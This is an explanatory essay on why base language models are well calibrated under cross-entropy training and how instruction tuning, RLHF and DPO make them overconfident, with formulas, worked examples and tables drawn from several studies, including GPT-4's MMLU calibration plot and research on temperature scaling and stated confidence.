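Gwern's website has a bibliography, the *'GPT calibration' tag*, that lists the passage as its own entry and correctly places it in the report's section on limitations. *Alignment is not free* (2025) is a blog post about a model upgrade that weakened a company's confidence signals. In a discussion of the post, its author mistakenly attributed the finding to "OpenAI's system card from GPT-4", OpenAI's companion document on the model's risks.

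*GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, an entry on Calibration Ledger, a website that collects calibration results, places the plot in "§3.2 of the system card". The entry's formal citation instead gives a section 3.2 called "Calibration" in the technical report. The report has no such section, and its section 3.2 is about predicting how well a model will write code. The entry also refers to multiple-choice "benchmarks", although OpenAI used part of a single benchmark.

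Some errors are more serious than a wrong section number because they change the finding. One forum reader wrongly assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 for an answer and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Another sensibly warned that worse calibration on one test doesn't imply worse calibration on other questions, but then wrote that RLHF had greatly improved accuracy on "the exact same test", citing Figure 7, which shows results on a different test, TruthfulQA.

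Published papers have also described the result too broadly. The *Open Problems* survey refers to "question-answering", which could include answers in free text. *RLHF Deciphered* goes further and says that for the base model "the probability of generating an answer" is often "directly proportional" to the probability that it is correct. A reader could take this to cover any answer GPT-4 might write, but OpenAI measured only the probabilities of four letters. Proportionality is also not enough for calibration. If a model's answers were right half as often as its confidence implied, accuracy would be proportional to confidence, but answers with 90% confidence would be right only 45% of the time.

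## Why next-word prediction calibrates a model and reward training can undo it

Base models become calibrated as a by-product of next-token prediction, because the training loss is higher when a model's probabilities are wrong. Reinforcement learning replaces that loss with a reward, and a model can often raise its reward by becoming more confident than its accuracy justifies.

### How cross-entropy penalises miscalibration

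The loss in next-token prediction is called cross-entropy. For each token of the training text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.36 for a token given a probability of 70%, and 1.20 for one given 30%. Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest expected loss by giving every token its true probability.

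Nakkiran and colleagues use the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If we count only whether the top answer was right, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, the lowest that any single confidence level can give at that accuracy. Training repeatedly makes changes that reduce the loss, so few improvements of this kind should remain in a well-trained base model.

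### Miscalibration as a slope

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a short derivation. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ the model's distribution. Choose a threshold, and let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above it. Their measure of miscalibration is

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

Here $\hat{p}(A)$ is the share of the model's output that falls in $A$, and $p(A)$ is the share of the training text that does.

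Now multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, then divide all the probabilities by whatever makes them add up to one again. The loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\big(s\,\hat{p}(A) + 1 - \hat{p}(A)\big)$$

When $s$ is above 1, texts in $A$ become more probable, and the second term is the resulting decrease in loss. The third term is the increase in loss from the division, which applies to every text. At $s = 1$, the slope of this curve is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$, so $\delta$ is the size of the slope. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ will reduce the loss.

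For instance, if the model puts 70% of its probability in $A$ but only 60% of the training text belongs there, the slope is 0.1. The best factor is about 0.64, which brings that probability down to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023, the same amount as in the example of the overconfident answers.

The argument has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues state. It uses a single threshold, so errors within $A$ can cancel out, and a small $\delta$ guarantees less than a small ECE does. It also assumes that the model can at least approximately represent the rescaled distribution and that training has come close to a minimum.

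Another limit is that the loss is computed on the training text, while researchers measure calibration on exams. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their version of the argument requires the loss to be near a minimum on each test set separately, which they consider plausible if the test resembles a reasonably large part of the training data. An unusual question format can break this assumption. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the calibration of their base models became much worse. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, seemed biased against that option.

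### When a proper loss is enough

Minimizing a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated model. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. The true probability is 0 on the left, 50% in the middle and 100% on the right. No S-shaped curve can follow those steps, so even the best one gives the wrong probabilities almost everywhere. Always predicting 50% would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

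Their condition for calibration is that nobody could lower the loss much by relabelling the model's confidences, for example by replacing every 70% with 60%. They allow only relabellings that change gradually with confidence, and call the largest possible saving the post-processing gap. For the squared error used in the Brier score, they prove that

$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

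where smCE is smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. If no relabelling can save more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. They prove a similar result for cross-entropy.

Logistic regression fails the condition because it cannot adjust its own output, for example by changing 70% to 60%. A deep neural network probably can, since a few extra layers would be enough. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect training to have already made such easy improvements in a state-of-the-art network, though they describe parts of this explanation as informal and speculative.

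Their account also explains why older image classifiers, such as the one Guo and colleagues recalibrated, were badly calibrated despite being trained with a proper loss. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their loss could be low on the training images but much higher on new ones. Large language models train on enormous datasets, often seeing each text only once, so the two losses stay close.

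Nakkiran and colleagues extended the theory to whole answers from language models. They predict that a base model will be calibrated if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is easy when the answer is a single letter, as in the GPT-4 figure, because the model's next-token probabilities are the probabilities of each answer, but hard when the model reasons at length first. In more than 650 experiments with open-ended questions, they measured confidence by sampling answers repeatedly and found that nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters.

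The theory relies on cross-entropy, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, although it does not rule it out. Instruction tuning still uses cross-entropy, but on a much smaller dataset than pretraining, such as the roughly 13,000 prompts used for InstructGPT. A model that fits so few examples too closely could lose calibration in the same way as the older image classifiers.

### What a reward does to probabilities

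Suppose a calibrated model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and receives one point for a right answer. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it earns 0.42 points on average, because it picks the 60% option only 60% of the time. If it always picks that option, it earns 0.60. Maximising the reward therefore moves the model to 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

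Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". They point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, a model trained only to maximise it would put all its probability on the best answer, or divide it among several that tied for best.

RLHF avoids complete collapse through the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The average of this penalty, leaving out the factor $\beta$, is known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The best distribution under the combined objective has an exact form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires

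$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \text{the same value for every answer } y$$

Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ the optimum. Training thus adds $r/\beta$ to the log-probability of each answer, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a one-point lead in reward makes an answer 7.4 times as likely relative to its rival as it was at the start. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

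*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s. The formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer. However, PPO and similar algorithms only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, so a real model may not reach the optimum.

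Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with $\pi_0$ as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. This update doesn't guarantee good probabilities, because the evidence is about which answers score well. A trained model's 92% therefore reflects the reward as well as the truth, and it will match the model's accuracy only by luck.

### When training acts like a temperature

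Lowering the temperature, the simplest form of sharpening, is equivalent to raising every probability to the same power and rescaling the results. The formula for $\pi^*$ produces exactly this if the reward rises in a straight line with the log-probability the starting model gave the answer:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b \log \pi_0(y \mid x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + b/\beta}$$

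The constant $a$ can differ between questions because it affects all the options equally. The slope $b$ must be the same on every question for a single temperature to describe the change. No other reward gives a pure change of temperature.

If $b$ is $1.5\beta$, the power is 2.5, and the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become about 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. The new model behaves like the original at a temperature of 0.4. Setting the new model's temperature to 2.5 completely undoes the change.

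Real reward models are unlikely to follow the log-probability this neatly. The table compares this case with two other invented rewards, starting from the same four probabilities. One is proportional to an option's chance of being right, here $5\beta$ times that chance, assuming the starting model is calibrated. The other gives the third option a bonus of $2\beta$ and the rest nothing.

| Reward | After training | After temperature 2.5 |
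|---|---|---|
| Rises with log-probability | 92%, 6%, 1%, 1% | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% |
| Rises with the chance of being right | 93%, 4%, 1%, 1% | 61%, 18%, 11%, 11% |
| Bonus for the third option | 37%, 12%, 45%, 6% | 31%, 20%, 34%, 15% |

In the second case, a temperature of 2.5 nearly restores the original probabilities even though the reward does not have the required form, so a successful repair shows only that training roughly sharpened the distribution. In the third case, the bonus changed the model's answer, and no temperature can change it back because temperature does not change how the options rank.

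### Anthropic's temperature repair

Kadavath and colleagues tested this in a "quick experiment" on RLHF models they had trained from the same base models used in the rest of their paper. A temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the RLHF models' calibration on three evaluations, although they give no ECE in the text from before or after the change.

The same temperature worked for all three tasks, which suggests that training had sharpened the probabilities by a similar factor throughout. Using a separate temperature for each task would have given weaker evidence, because each could have compensated for a different problem. Kadavath and colleagues also mention earlier Anthropic tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

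They concluded cautiously that the result "provides hope that good calibration can survive some forms of finetuning", but that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair. The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests why. A smaller $\beta$ gives differences in reward more weight relative to the starting probabilities, so any preference unrelated to correctness has a larger effect. If the distribution collapses completely, every option has a probability of 0 or 100%, and no temperature can recover the original probabilities.

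A single temperature may also fit some inputs better than others. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) proposes a more flexible correction for RLHF models. It compares this correction with ordinary temperature scaling on MMLU and two sets of free-response questions, using chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen.

Changing the temperature does not necessarily change how certain a model sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), researchers raised the temperature to its maximum and found that models still preferred phrases expressing certainty to those expressing doubt. They concluded that calibrating a model's probabilities and calibrating its language are separate problems.

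### What this implies for GPT-4

OpenAI published no temperature correction for GPT-4, so its calibration plot can't show whether post-training only sharpened the model's probabilities or changed them in some other way. Anyone with access to the probabilities could easily test this by choosing a temperature on one set of MMLU questions, applying it to another, and checking whether the post-trained model's four-option ECE fell from 0.074 back towards the base model's 0.007. If it did, the probabilities would still contain most of the information about which answers were doubtful, but on the wrong scale.

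Sharpening alone could have produced a calibration error of 0.074 only if OpenAI's subset was somewhat harder than the whole benchmark. Sharpening leaves accuracy unchanged, so the ceiling of $(1-a)/2$ on error from overconfidence would apply with $a$ equal to the base model's accuracy. For the ceiling to be at least 0.074, that accuracy would have to be 85.2% or less on the subset, compared with 86.4% on all of MMLU.

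The medical results from Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was sharpened less than Anthropic's model, at least on those questions. If training had raised a calibrated model's probabilities to the power 2.5, an answer now at 96% would have started at between 65% and 78%, depending on how the other three options shared the remaining 4%. Such answers would then be right about 65% to 78% of the time. GPT-4's answers at that confidence were right 93% of the time. A temperature of about 1.2 would correct an error of that size, so there is no reason to assume that Anthropic's 2.5 would also suit GPT-4.

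If GPT-4's training affected other subjects differently, one temperature would improve calibration on some questions and worsen it on others.

### Must a model that never errs be uncalibrated?

Kalai and colleagues also argue that language models which never make errors "must not be calibrated". They measure calibration with $\delta$, which compares the model's output with its training text and does not directly compare confidence with accuracy. Their claim is therefore consistent with the everyday sense of calibration, in which a forecaster who is always certain and always right is perfectly calibrated.

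Suppose that 80% of the replies to questions about obscure people's birthdays in the training text give the correct date and 20% are "I don't know", and that the model has no way to work out the dates. One model imitates the text as well as it can, replying "I don't know" 20% of the time and spreading the other 80% evenly over 365 dates. Another model always replies "I don't know".

In the theory, the threshold is one divided by the number of wrong replies, here 1/364 or about 0.27%. The first model gives each date about 0.22%, so only "I don't know" is above the threshold. That reply makes up 20% of both the model's output and the training text, so its $\delta$ is zero, even though the model gets the birthday wrong almost 80% of the time. The second model never makes a mistake, but "I don't know" makes up 100% of its output and only 20% of the training text, so its $\delta$ is 0.8.

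The general result is a lower bound on the error rate:

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$V$ is the set of valid replies to a question and $E$ is the set of wrong ones. Imagine a test in which half the replies are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. The test classifies a reply as valid if the model gives it a probability above the threshold, and $m$ is the share of replies classified incorrectly. For both birthday models, $m$ is 0.4 because the correct dates fall below the threshold. With two valid replies and 364 wrong ones, the bound is about $0.795 - \delta$, so a model with no errors must have a $\delta$ of at least 0.795.

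The model that always says "I don't know" is calibrated in the everyday sense, because if that reply counts as valid, the model is 100% confident and right 100% of the time. Its large $\delta$ means only that it has stopped imitating the training text, which is what a developer would want here. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the paper that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

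The claim applies only when some facts are impossible to learn from the training data. A model that reproduced an error-free training distribution exactly would make no errors and have a $\delta$ of zero. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but say it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

Two of the same researchers had linked the theory to GPT-4 in an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). They reprinted the figure and wrote in the caption that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, "as suggested by our model". They also cautioned there that the figure shows calibration on a multiple-choice test, while their theory concerns the facts a model generates when it writes freely.

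For multiple-choice questions with one correct option and no "I don't know", Kalai and colleagues prove a separate error bound with no calibration term. A model that put 100% probability on the correct letter every time would make no mistakes and have an ECE of zero. Under this theory, GPT-4 could therefore make fewer errors on MMLU without losing calibration.

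## Experiments that separate the stages of post-training

Researchers can test the stages of post-training separately on open models, because they can run the training themselves or download versions that developers saved during it. OpenAI's figure did not separate the stages. Three teams ran such tests between 2023 and 2025, and each gave a different explanation.

### Instruction tuning without RLHF

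In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China started with LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, and instruction-tuned it on one of two datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions and answers that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written examples. From OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, the team used 11,000 English exchanges. They cut the datasets to the same size when comparing them and trained for three epochs, or passes through the data.

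They measured top-answer ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions with five solved examples in the prompt. The results appear in bar charts, and the text mostly gives their ranking without the values.

Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse on all three tasks. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the main change was in the model's confidence. Training on Alpaca did the most harm. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but its calibration got worse in later epochs. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its answers are too similar to one another. When they plotted the answers by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread, though they admit that the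 link to calibration is mostly intuition.

The harm was smaller with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Further epochs with LoRA often changed ECE by only about 0.001, while full fine-tuning made it visibly worse.

The team then ran PPO for three epochs on the model already trained on Alpaca for three epochs. ECE did not rise significantly. If the same was true of GPT-4, a calibration plot made just before PPO would have looked much like the right panel of OpenAI's figure, and the papers that cite the figure as evidence against RLHF would be wrong about which stage caused the miscalibration.

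However, the evidence that RLHF is harmless is weaker than the evidence against instruction tuning. The team ran PPO with LoRA, which may have prevented damage that full training would have done. Their list of settings gives no value for $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they don't report how much the reward rose, so readers can't tell how far PPO moved the model. The experiment also covered only one small model, with replies of at most 128 tokens and preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that RLHF "might not do further harm" to a model that has already had instruction tuning.

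Later work supports their main finding. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tuned several base models on three instruction datasets, with no preference training afterwards. The table gives top-answer ECE on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Instruction data | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.113 |
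| Tulu 3 | 0.096 | 0.050 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.038 |

Alpaca again gave the worst calibration. OpenHermes gave the best, although it also consists mostly of text written by models, so synthetic data does not always harm calibration as much as Alpaca did.

Huang, Lu and Zeng reduced the error further with label smoothing. They trained the model to put about 90% probability on the next token in each example answer, rather than 100%, and to spread the rest evenly over the vocabulary. For Mistral-7B tuned on OpenHermes, this lowered ECE from 0.071 to 0.014, and accuracy stayed at 60.2%.

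### Which answer, and in which format

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their chat versions on MMLU and six other tasks. On average, every chat model had a higher top-answer ECE than its base model. In the larger models, the accuracy gap shrank or reversed but the calibration gap remained, so the effect is not limited to small models.

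Some of the chat models were versions of Vicuna, whose developers fine-tuned Llama on conversations that users had shared online. They didn't use reinforcement learning, yet Vicuna was clearly overconfident on MMLU, which is further evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can damage calibration.

He and colleagues argue that the probability of an answer letter mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Answer uncertainty is about which option is right. Format uncertainty is about how to reply, for instance whether to begin with a letter or with "Let's think step by step". For a question $x$ and a reply $y$ in format $F$, they write

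$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{p(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}} \; \underbrace{p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

He and colleagues used the raw probability of each answer letter and did not rescale the four probabilities to sum to one. This can make a model look underconfident. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of starting its answer with one of the four letters, and when it does, it picks B 70% of the time. The raw probability of B is then 42%. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the model looks badly underconfident, even though its choice between the options is perfectly calibrated.

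The researchers labelled the options "(A)", "(B)" and so on to separate the model's uncertainty about the answer from its uncertainty about the format. The probability of the opening bracket shows how inclined the model is to answer with a letter. Once the bracket is in the prompt, the letter probabilities mostly reflect the choice of answer.

With plain letters as answer labels and no solved examples, the base models were underconfident on MMLU because they gave the letters little probability in total. After five solved examples taught them the format, they were well calibrated. The chat models were overconfident with or without examples and with either style of label. Uncertainty about the format can't explain this, because it would lower their confidence.

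He and colleagues tested this by training a 13-billion-parameter Llama with LoRA to judge whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The training loss counted only the opening bracket in one version, only the answer letter in another, and both in a third. The model trained only on the bracket scored about as well on MMLU without solved examples as the base model did with five, and its confidence and ECE were similar too. The other two models became overconfident. A model can thus learn to reply in the right format without losing calibration, at least on multiple-choice questions. The team doesn't know how to separate format from answer in open-ended replies.

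They attribute the overconfidence to the training data, which give each question a single answer and express no doubt about it. This can't be the full explanation, because ordinary text also has only one next token at each point, and base models trained on it are well calibrated. The change of task may matter more. A model may learn to be very confident about pairs of Quora questions, where its answers are usually correct after training, and carry that confidence over to harder exam questions.

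He and colleagues also examined the stages of RLHF, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models from the AlpacaFarm research project. On MMLU questions without solved examples, average confidence rose after instruction tuning and again after PPO, regardless of how accuracy changed. This seems to conflict with the finding that PPO did no further harm to calibration, though higher confidence doesn't always mean a higher ECE. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the AlpacaFarm model learned from human preferences and its prompts contained no solved examples.

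### Using the base model as a guide

He and colleagues propose a form of temperature scaling as a correction. For each task, they choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. They needed only five solved questions per task, which they arranged in every possible order to create 120 prompts.

Five questions are too few for ordinary temperature scaling, because a model may get all five right by luck and appear to deserve complete confidence. The base model's probabilities are more informative than five right-or-wrong results.

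The table shows the simple average of top-answer ECE across the 57 MMLU subjects for Llama-2-Chat 70B, calculated from the results for each subject.

| Correction | Average ECE | Subjects made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | – |
| Temperature fitted to five correct answers | 0.150 | 23 |
| Temperature of 2.5 for every subject | 0.112 | 15 |
| Temperature fitted to the base model | 0.096 | 8 |

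Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5 worked fairly well on average but raised ECE on marketing questions from 0.065 to 0.178. Post-training had evidently sharpened the model's probabilities more in some subjects than in others. Fitting to the base model did better overall, but it works only with access to a well-calibrated base model.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame preference optimization, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers. RLHF with PPO is one method. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and reduces this loss on each pair of answers:

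$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to that of the rejected answer $y_l$, compared with the starting model $\pi_0$.

Xiao and colleagues define preference collapse as a model favouring one answer more strongly than people do:

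$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers and the model chooses that answer 95% of the time, the model's preferences have collapsed.

This can happen even when training works exactly as intended. A reward model that fits human preferences perfectly gives two answers a difference in reward equal to the log odds that a person prefers the first. Putting this into the formula for the best model under RLHF gives

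$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $P$ is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. DPO has the same optimum. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, a preference of 70% to 30% becomes odds of about 4,800 to 1. The odds would match people's preferences only if $\beta$ were 1.

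Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency spreads to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. All four chat models they tested were overconfident, but they chart the separate stages for only one, a version of Llama 3.1 from the open Tulu 3 project. They therefore offer little direct evidence that preference optimization causes overconfidence in general. They also left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was already decent.

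Vicuna, one of the four, counts against their explanation. They call it an RLHF model, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 shared conversations. Its top-answer ECE was 0.142, not far below the 0.156 of Olmo 2, which was trained with DPO.

### When calibration can be restored

Xiao and colleagues also ask when a model can regain its calibration without losing accuracy. Let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy that current methods could achieve in a model with an ECE of zero. They call a model with accuracy below $a^*$ "calibratable", because it could reach an ECE of zero without becoming less accurate, and a model above $a^*$ "non-calibratable", because some calibration error must remain if it keeps its accuracy.

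They also prove that, for any accuracy $a$, some model has an error of at most

$$2\,|a^* - a|$$

Here the error is the average distance between the model's probabilities and the ideal model's. This distance is never smaller than the ECE computed separately for each letter. If $a^*$ were 60%, for example, some model with 55% accuracy would have an error of at most 0.10.

The distinction is hard to apply because nobody knows $a^*$ for a real model. Xiao and colleagues leave locating the threshold to further research. The distinction is also less fundamental than it seems, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy brings top-answer ECE to zero, whatever that accuracy is. "Non-calibratable" can therefore only describe what a network can learn to output by itself.

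Their practical method fine-tunes the chat model on exam questions, computing the loss only on the correct letter. They trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other datasets and tested on another 2,000. A second version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The table shows top-answer ECE, with accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Trained on letters | Trained on questions and letters |
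|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 (62%) | 0.113 (62%) | 0.024 (64%) | 0.090 (83%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 (43%) | 0.060 (43%) | 0.038 (45%) | 0.047 (60%) |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 (62%) | 0.067 (62%) | 0.054 (66%) | 0.099 (85%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 (63%) | 0.080 (63%) | 0.065 (65%) | 0.098 (83%) |

Training on the letters greatly improved calibration and slightly raised accuracy. The second version raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, but by only 2 to 8 points on a science exam from outside the training data, so most of the gain was probably specific to the training datasets. The general quality of the models' replies, as judged by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, stayed about the same with both versions.

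Whether training on the letters beats temperature scaling depends on the measure. When Xiao and colleagues scored all the answer options, which is closer to what OpenAI did, temperature scaling did better for all four models on the familiar datasets. For Tulu 3, the error was 0.034 with temperature scaling and 0.058 with training on the letters.

The repair is also supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the same kind of training that damaged calibration in the Alpaca experiments, but its training questions closely resemble the test questions. This fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues that a model is calibrated on a test if its loss on that test is near a minimum. Instruction tuning therefore does not always harm calibration, and its effect depends heavily on the training data.

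### Can all three be right?

Two studies from 2026 help reconcile the findings. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the Tulu 3 model after each stage of its training. They asked it 22,267 short factual questions and used the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities as its confidence. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

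| Stage completed | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence | Share of all answers at that confidence that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of such answers. The base model met this standard, and every later stage moved the model further from it, so calibration can get worse at more than one stage. These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because they are not ECEs and the questions were not multiple choice.

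*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on identical data, starting from a small Qwen3 chat model. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In the DPO runs on classification tasks, the preferred reply was always the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label. Because the preferences never conflicted, the loss kept falling as the model became more certain.

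Comparisons between base models and finished chat models can't show which stage changed the calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration in the tuned models in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. But models released as "instruction-tuned" have often had preference training as well, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues likewise use the term for post-training as a whole.

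Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning, He and colleagues to both instruction tuning and learning from preferences, and Xiao and colleagues to preference optimization. All three can be right about the harm they identify, because a model can lose calibration at several stages, but their explanations can't all be complete. Vicuna became overconfident without preference optimization, and Tulu 3's calibration got worse during DPO, after instruction tuning.

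Both stages may therefore have contributed to GPT-4's loss of calibration. Each stage's contribution depends on the training data and on how much the stage changed the model, and OpenAI has disclosed neither.

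## What chat models say about their own confidence

Post-training made the probabilities GPT-4 assigns to answer letters less reliable, but a chat model can also write its confidence as a number. If that number matches accuracy better than the probabilities do, the model has kept some of the information missing from the probabilities, and any user can read it.

### Asking GPT-4 for a number

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested the calibration of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The models answered, in their own words, 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

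The simplest prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one. A third asked the model to choose a phrase, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The researchers converted these phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. In a second version, they corrected the numbers using known answers, replacing the survey values with GPT-4's accuracy on other questions where it had used the same phrase.

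The table shows GPT-4's top-answer ECE. The first row is the model's own probability for its answer, estimated by sampling.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled probability | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess, stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, stated probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, value from survey | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
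| Phrase, value from observed accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

The ECEs that Tian and colleagues report must be ordinary ECEs rather than averages of squared gaps, although the paper describes the metric as an average "(squared) error". A Brier score is never lower than the average squared gap, but one of Claude 1's results has a Brier score of 0.340 and an ECE of 0.358.

Stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probability in every row. On SciQ, the gain was small with a single guess, and most of the improvement came from asking for four, which leaves less probability for the first. The extra guesses didn't help GPT-4 separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The study's measure of that, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, fell slightly on SciQ, from 0.843 with one guess to 0.815 with four. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 was badly calibrated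 by every method except the one that used known answers.

The evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than sampled probability was weaker for the other models. With one guess, Claude 1's stated confidence was better calibrated on only one of the three question sets, and Claude 2's on two. Llama 2 Chat's stated confidence had a lower ECE on all three, but was worse at separating right from wrong answers on TriviaQA and SciQ. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step first did not noticeably help.

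### Why the probabilities came from samples

In 2023, outsiders could get only text from GPT-4, so Tian and colleagues estimated its token probabilities by sampling its answer to each question ten times. Nori and colleagues had inside access to the probabilities.

Ten samples give only a coarse estimate of an answer's probability. An answer with a true probability of 90% will appear in all ten samples about 35% of the time, giving an estimate of 100%. An answer with a true probability of 99.9% will nearly always get the same estimate. Temperature scaling cannot separate answers that have the same estimate, so sampling may have made GPT-4's probabilities look worse than they were. However, when the team repeated the GPT-3.5 test with 20 samples, calibration did not meaningfully improve.

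The sampled probabilities also differ from those in OpenAI's figure, which are for the four answer letters supplied with each question. In the study, GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than one estimate of its probabilities on open-ended questions, but this doesn't show that its stated confidence would also have been better calibrated on MMLU.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with answer-token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two measures had similar ECEs, with stated confidence often slightly better. But the models reasoned before answering, which the researchers warn biases the probability of the final letter, so the comparison favoured stated confidence.

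### Clustering at high values

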